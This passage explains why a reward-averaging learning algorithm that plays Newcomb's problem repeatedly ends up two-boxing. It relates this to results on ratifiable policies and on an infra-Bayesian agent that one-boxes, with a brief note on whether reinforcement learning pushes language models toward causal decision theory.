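A simpler program with no philosophical views shows the same effect. Many learning algorithms record the average reward after each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest average. Suppose such a program plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knows how often the program takes one box, but not what it will do in any given round.

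If the program takes one box 90% of the time, the opaque box is full 90% of the time. One-boxing then earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $10, so the program shifts towards two-boxing. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, but two-boxing still earns $1 more. Eventually the program always takes both boxes and gets $1 a round, whereas always taking one box would have earned it $10 a round.

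The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If it could foresee each individual choice, one-boxing would earn $10 and two-boxing $1, and the same program would learn to take one box. An algorithm like this has no built-in assumption about causation. It learns to take the actions that earn more in its trials, and those trials vary single actions, not its overall policy.

In 2021, James Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse proved a general result about environments that respond to an agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as showing that algorithms that learn the values of actions can settle only on ratifiable policies, meaning policies that still look best once the agent has adopted them. These may not be the policies that earn the most. Anthropic mentions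 a related argument that reinforcement learning might push language models towards CDT, but its more capable models have moved away from CDT. This trend is compatible with the 2021 result if little of the models' training so far has involved copies or predictors that respond to their policies.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that compares whole policies instead. It uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility. Such an agent considers a set of possible worlds and chooses the policy whose worst result across them is best. With the same $1 and $10 prizes, their agent took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55, the threshold given by Lewis's formula.

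The agent took one box because its model let the forecast vary with its policy, as updateless decision theory does. Caution about the worst case contributed little to this success, and learning contributed nothing, because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Aryal and colleagues write that it chose the best action "for the correct reason", but causalists reject letting the forecast vary with the policy.
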